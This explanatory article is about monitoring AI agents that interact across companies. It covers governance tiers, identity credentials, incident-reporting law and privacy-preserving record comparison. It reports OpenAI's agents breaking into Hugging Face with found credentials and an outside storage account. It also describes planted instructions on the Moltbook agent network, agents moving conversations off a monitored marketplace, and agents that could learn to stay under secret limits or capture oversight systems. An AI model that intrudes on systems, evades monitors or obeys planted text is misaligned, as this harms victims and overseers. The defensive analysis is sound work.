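OpenAI could search its own servers for traces of its agents, but once those agents entered Hugging Face, part of the evidence was on another company's machines. The purchasing network has this problem with every order, because the supplier's sales agent runs on the supplier's systems. Arora told The Indian Express that when two companies' agents interact, no single company can see the whole interaction, and that there aren't yet good tools for watching it.

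### Who holds which records

Suppose the firm finds its laptop supplier through an online marketplace. The researcher asks for a quote, the sales agent answers, and both agents run on models that their principals rent from AI developers.

| Party | Records it has | Records it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its four agents' trajectories, its messages with the sales agent, its payments | The sales agent's instructions and reasoning, and what it told other buyers |
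| The supplier | The sales agent's trajectory and its messages with every buyer | What the firm's agents told each other |
| The marketplace | Every listing, price, order and message on its platform | The agents' reasoning, and anything they write elsewhere |
| A model's developer | The text that passes through its model, for as long as it keeps it | What happened outside the model, and which customers' requests belong to the same purchase |

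In the fake supplier example, the marketplace might notice that a week-old seller is quoting to thirty buyers, and the firm can find out that its planner restated a claim as fact, but neither can see both. If both agents run on the same developer's models, that developer processes both halves of the conversation. But it stores them under different customers, may have promised not to combine them, and has no shared identifier to connect them. If the supplier runs an open model on its own computers, no developer sees the supplier's half.

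Some harms are visible only from the marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe buyers' agents that all respond to the same price cut. Say one supplier lowers its price by €5 and 5,000 agents switch to it within a minute. The supplier runs short and raises its price, so all 5,000 move to the next cheapest supplier, which also runs short and raises its price. Prices swing and orders fail, but each buyer's log shows only an agent that found a better price. This case is harder for any monitoring scheme than the fake supplier because no agent made a mistake.

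### Three tiers of governance

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that the interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who governs | Monitoring it allows | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Full trajectories and traces, with the power to stop any agent | Testing whole systems, approving agents with broad tasks, keeping reasoning readable, sharing data on failures |
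| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules, or a platform's rules | Each organisation watches its own agents; shared logs and platform-wide statistics cover what passes between them | Incompatible standards from different vendors, and shared tests for agents with opposing interests |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Each organisation watches its own agents and trusts no others; anything more depends on volunteers | Trusted identities, reputations that fake accounts can't inflate, ways to halt a failure across platforms, detecting groups that gain too much capability, keeping communication readable |

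The four purchasing agents are in the singular tier when they deal with each other, and the marketplace is in the federated tier. A supplier that the researcher finds on the open web puts the firm in the open tier, so a single purchase can involve all three tiers.

A firm can also drop a tier without deciding to. If the sales agent suggests continuing in a chat outside the marketplace and the researcher agrees, the marketplace can no longer read the conversation. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape and recommend limiting agents to a list of approved services.

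Much of the federated tier is predicted but does not exist yet. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but Reid and colleagues note that humans still negotiate on the suppliers' side. Organisations therefore have time to agree on shared records before most of the agents that need them exist, but they have little experience of which records will matter.

### What Moltbook's public posts can't show

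Open networks let outsiders study agents without anyone's permission. One example is Moltbook, a social network for agents. Reid and colleagues report that a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam documented 506 attempts there in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents that read the posts. One actor had published 60 duplicates, so there were fewer attackers than attempts.

The posts don't show which agents read them or how many obeyed, so a researcher can't estimate the chance of transmission. If an agent read a post and then disclosed a password, the evidence would be in its trajectory, on its principal's computer.

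Public data also reveal little about who controls the accounts. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind them. If those people owned all the accounts, each had an average of about 88. A hundred agents that endorse the same claim may therefore all belong to one person.

Another security disclosure reported that anyone could edit a post without logging in, so the text a researcher collected might not be what agents had read. Researchers can save posts as they appear, but they still won't know which version a particular agent read. The 506 attempts are good evidence that people or agents try to plant instructions on such networks, but researchers can learn almost nothing from them about how much harm such attempts do.

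### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it had traces of the attack on its own servers, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible. Neither company knew that the other had the rest of the evidence, and even the alert of 19 July gave OpenAI no sign of a connection.

The link came through another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. While examining what its agents had done, OpenAI found that they had used an account there to store files for their attacks. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among those files and told Hugging Face. Three things then matched:

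- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.
- The hostname (network address) of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- So did the same account at Organization 1.

The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have also used the same outside account and left the address of OpenAI's server, so the three matches together leave little doubt.

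This is OpenAI's version of events. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether the name alone would have pointed to OpenAI. If the name was enough, Hugging Face might have identified the source earlier.

The match also depended on some luck. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in, the agents had left their files in an account that OpenAI could find, and somebody then asked the right company. A shared trace identifier would not have helped, because an agent that breaks into a server has no reason to pass one on. Schemes that rely on agents to identify themselves are useful between trading partners, but investigators of a break-in have to compare what the intruder left behind.

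### Identity that other firms can check

A supplier has no reason to trust an identifier that the firm has issued to its own agent unless somebody else vouches for it. A verifiable credential can do this. Its issuer checks the firm's legal identity and signs a statement that a particular agent acts for the firm. The agent shows this statement to the supplier's sales agent, whose software checks the signature with the issuer's public key. Both sides can then record which principal they dealt with.

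Organisations can already see agents' activity in some cases. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for verifiable credentials are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because the issuer can't reliably reach everyone who might check them. Current systems let credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

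The US standards institute, NIST, is still working on agent identity. In February, its cybersecurity centre asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026) whether agent identities should be tied to organisational boundaries and how to enforce that. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

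Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access. It should also leave a record that it can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

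NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts voluntary guidelines rather than binding rules. In August, an intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported.

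Voluntary schemes also leave larger gaps than their membership suggests. If 60% of organisations join and agents meet at random, both sides have a checkable identity in only 36% of meetings between two organisations. For purchases that involve three organisations, all three have one in only 22% of cases.

Knowing the agents' identities shows who took part in a harm but not what caused it. In the switching case, perfect credentials would show that the 5,000 agents belong to 5,000 different buyers, all of whom behaved reasonably. This would at least rule out one buyer posing as many. If two sales agents have matching prices, credentials could show that both work for the same owner, but not whether one copies the other.

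### Incident reports and the law

Shared reports could warn other firms about the fake supplier before it reaches them. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor already exist, but they mostly contain harms that have become public. Reid and colleagues point out that companies discover many subtler failures internally but rarely share them, to protect their reputations. They suggest that organisations in a federated system should have to report incidents to each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes information hubs that only vetted people and designated monitoring systems can read, so that attackers can't learn from the reports.

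Legal duties to report are narrower than either proposal. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the EU AI Act will require providers of those systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The loss of €36,000 would probably not count as a serious incident, and an ordinary purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system.

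The EU's definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so a harm with several contributors can count. But a provider has to report only once it has established a link between its own system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the switching case, each provider would find that its agent had chosen the cheaper laptop, and all of them could conclude in good faith that they had nothing to report.

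California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that materially contributes to a disaster, even if it isn't the only cause, but the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires a firm that only uses agents, such as the purchasing firm, to report incidents.

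These duties are mainly to inform authorities, which doesn't necessarily help other organisations that the agents reached. Parnes (2026) similarly argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. A duty that begins when the developer becomes aware would have come too late to warn Hugging Face in July, because Hugging Face found the break-in first.

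### Records that a platform keeps

A marketplace already records prices, orders and messages. Reid and colleagues propose joining these to records that each participant keeps. Every organisation would sign the log of what its agents did, a shared identity system would connect the logs, and a tamper-evident store would show if anyone changed them later.

Suppose the sales agent offers forty laptops for €36,000, with delivery by Friday. Before the order becomes binding, each agent submits a signed statement of the terms. If the supplier's agent lists Friday as the shipping date and the firm's agent lists it as the delivery date, software can hold the order until a person has looked at it. But this check doesn't catch a fake supplier that signs matching terms for laptops it doesn't have.

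When many agents switch suppliers at once, the marketplace operator is the natural monitor. It can count how many agents switch in the same minute, delay new orders, and pause trading if the swings grow, as stock exchanges do. But if the agents use several marketplaces, each operator sees only part of the swing. Reid and colleagues add that no standards body has brought operators together to coordinate such pauses, and that it's unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted trade.

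Collusion is harder for a platform to handle because sellers profit from keeping prices high and have little reason to share the records that would reveal it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the platform's rules to require sharing. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale also gains from high prices, so it may not look hard for collusion unless it fears losing buyers.

### Independent bodies that watch agent markets

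Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent bodies with the authority to monitor agent markets, investigate incidents and intervene. Certified people would do this work with the help of software, looking for patterns such as money moving in circles or supposedly independent agents fixing prices together. The exact triggers for intervention would stay secret, because an agent that knows the limit is 1,000 orders a minute might learn to place 999.

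The proposal requires much other infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with monitored gateways between them. Every agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner, and a ledger that nobody can rewrite would record transactions and decisions. They are planning for a future in which many specialised agents together reach general intelligence, and they acknowledge that many of the measures don't fully exist yet. But a body that can compare both sales agents' records would be useful even without such a powerful collective, including when the agents are only selling ordinary laptops.

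Fuel pricing is a partial precedent. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms, and found that margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors, according to Reid and colleagues. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate with each other. Outsiders could study this because German stations have to report their price changes to a public authority. These algorithms weren't language models, and higher margins alone don't prove collusion. But the case shows that outside researchers can find a market-wide pattern without reading any company's internal records, if the relevant price data are available.

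An overseer also needs to know whom to hold responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from corporate law, which holds a company liable as a whole rather than blaming one employee. That could work for agents that share an owner or contract. It suits the 5,000 buyers badly because they never formed a group and have no shared funds to pay from. Slowing their trading is probably a better remedy than holding them liable.

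### Comparing records without revealing them

Two firms may want to check whether the same fake supplier cheated them both, but without showing each other every account they have paid. They can do this with a technique called private set intersection, which uses two secrets to protect the account numbers. If the firms only scrambled the numbers with a public method, anyone could scramble every possible number and look for matches.

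Each firm turns an account number into a code. It raises the code to a secret power, here 3 for the first firm and 5 for the second, and keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed number, here 23. The firms then exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's.

| Account | Firm that has it | Code | After its own secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 2 | 8 | 16 |
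| B | First | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| B | Second | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| C | Second | 16 | 6 | 9 |

Both firms get 12 for account B, because the order in which they apply the powers doesn't matter: (3³)⁵ = (3⁵)³. The first firm learns that they share account B, but for account C it sees only the numbers 6 and 9. It could work backwards from numbers this small, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

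OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared stolen credentials in this way without disclosing the rest, though each would first have had to suspect the other. The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a planted command that an agent has reworded, because the new wording gets a different code. A dishonest firm could enter thousands of guessed account numbers to find out which ones the other has paid, so the firms have to limit how many numbers each may submit.

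Organisations can use a different method to share a total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose 400, 900 and 700 agents switch supplier on three marketplaces in the same minute. The marketplaces agree on random adjustments that add up to zero, such as +50, −80 and +30, with each marketplace knowing only its own. They report 450, 820 and 730, which still add up to the true total of 2,000. An overseer could detect the swing from that total without learning how many agents switched on each marketplace.

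In a similar effort in 2025, 13 banks in a trial by Swift, the international payments network, improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. Reid and colleagues describe such monitoring as still at an early stage for open networks of agents. Deciding which quantities to compare and persuading enough organisations to take part are harder than the mathematics.

### Objections to shared monitoring

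Monitoring agents more closely also means monitoring people more closely. If every agent has a permanent identity linked to a verified person, whoever keeps the records can find out what that person buys, reads and asks about. The same link would help expose one person behind a thousand Moltbook accounts. As a compromise, a platform could see only that an agent has an accountable principal, while an independent issuer keeps the name and reveals it only after a serious incident. This protects people only if the issuer resists pressure to reveal names more freely.

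Trade secrets are at risk too. The researcher's reasoning might include the highest price the firm would accept, which the supplier would want to know. Agents are also poor at keeping secrets. Reid and colleagues report that Mireshghallah and colleagues found a privacy leak rate of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings with several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. Anything an agent leaks into a message would also enter the shared log. Sharing price records with competitors could make collusion easier, because each seller could see immediately when another undercut it. Sellers should therefore send such records to the overseer and not to each other.

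The overseer then becomes powerful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that companies, or eventually the agents themselves, could capture central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. A marketplace that also sells laptops could study its rivals' negotiations, and one that controls identities could shut out a competitor. Dividing different powers among several overseers would reduce this danger, but each would have less of the record, which is the problem shared monitoring was meant to solve.

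The cost falls hardest on small firms. If joining a shared log costs €20,000 a year, the purchasing firm pays about €0.17 for each of its 120,000 annual purchases, while a firm with 500 purchases pays €40 for each. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to take a firm's size into account. But a small firm's agent can pass on a planted command just as easily as a large firm's, so exempting small firms entirely would leave a gap in the record. A marketplace could keep the logs for its smallest members and spread the cost over all sales, though the marketplace would then hold even more of everyone's records.
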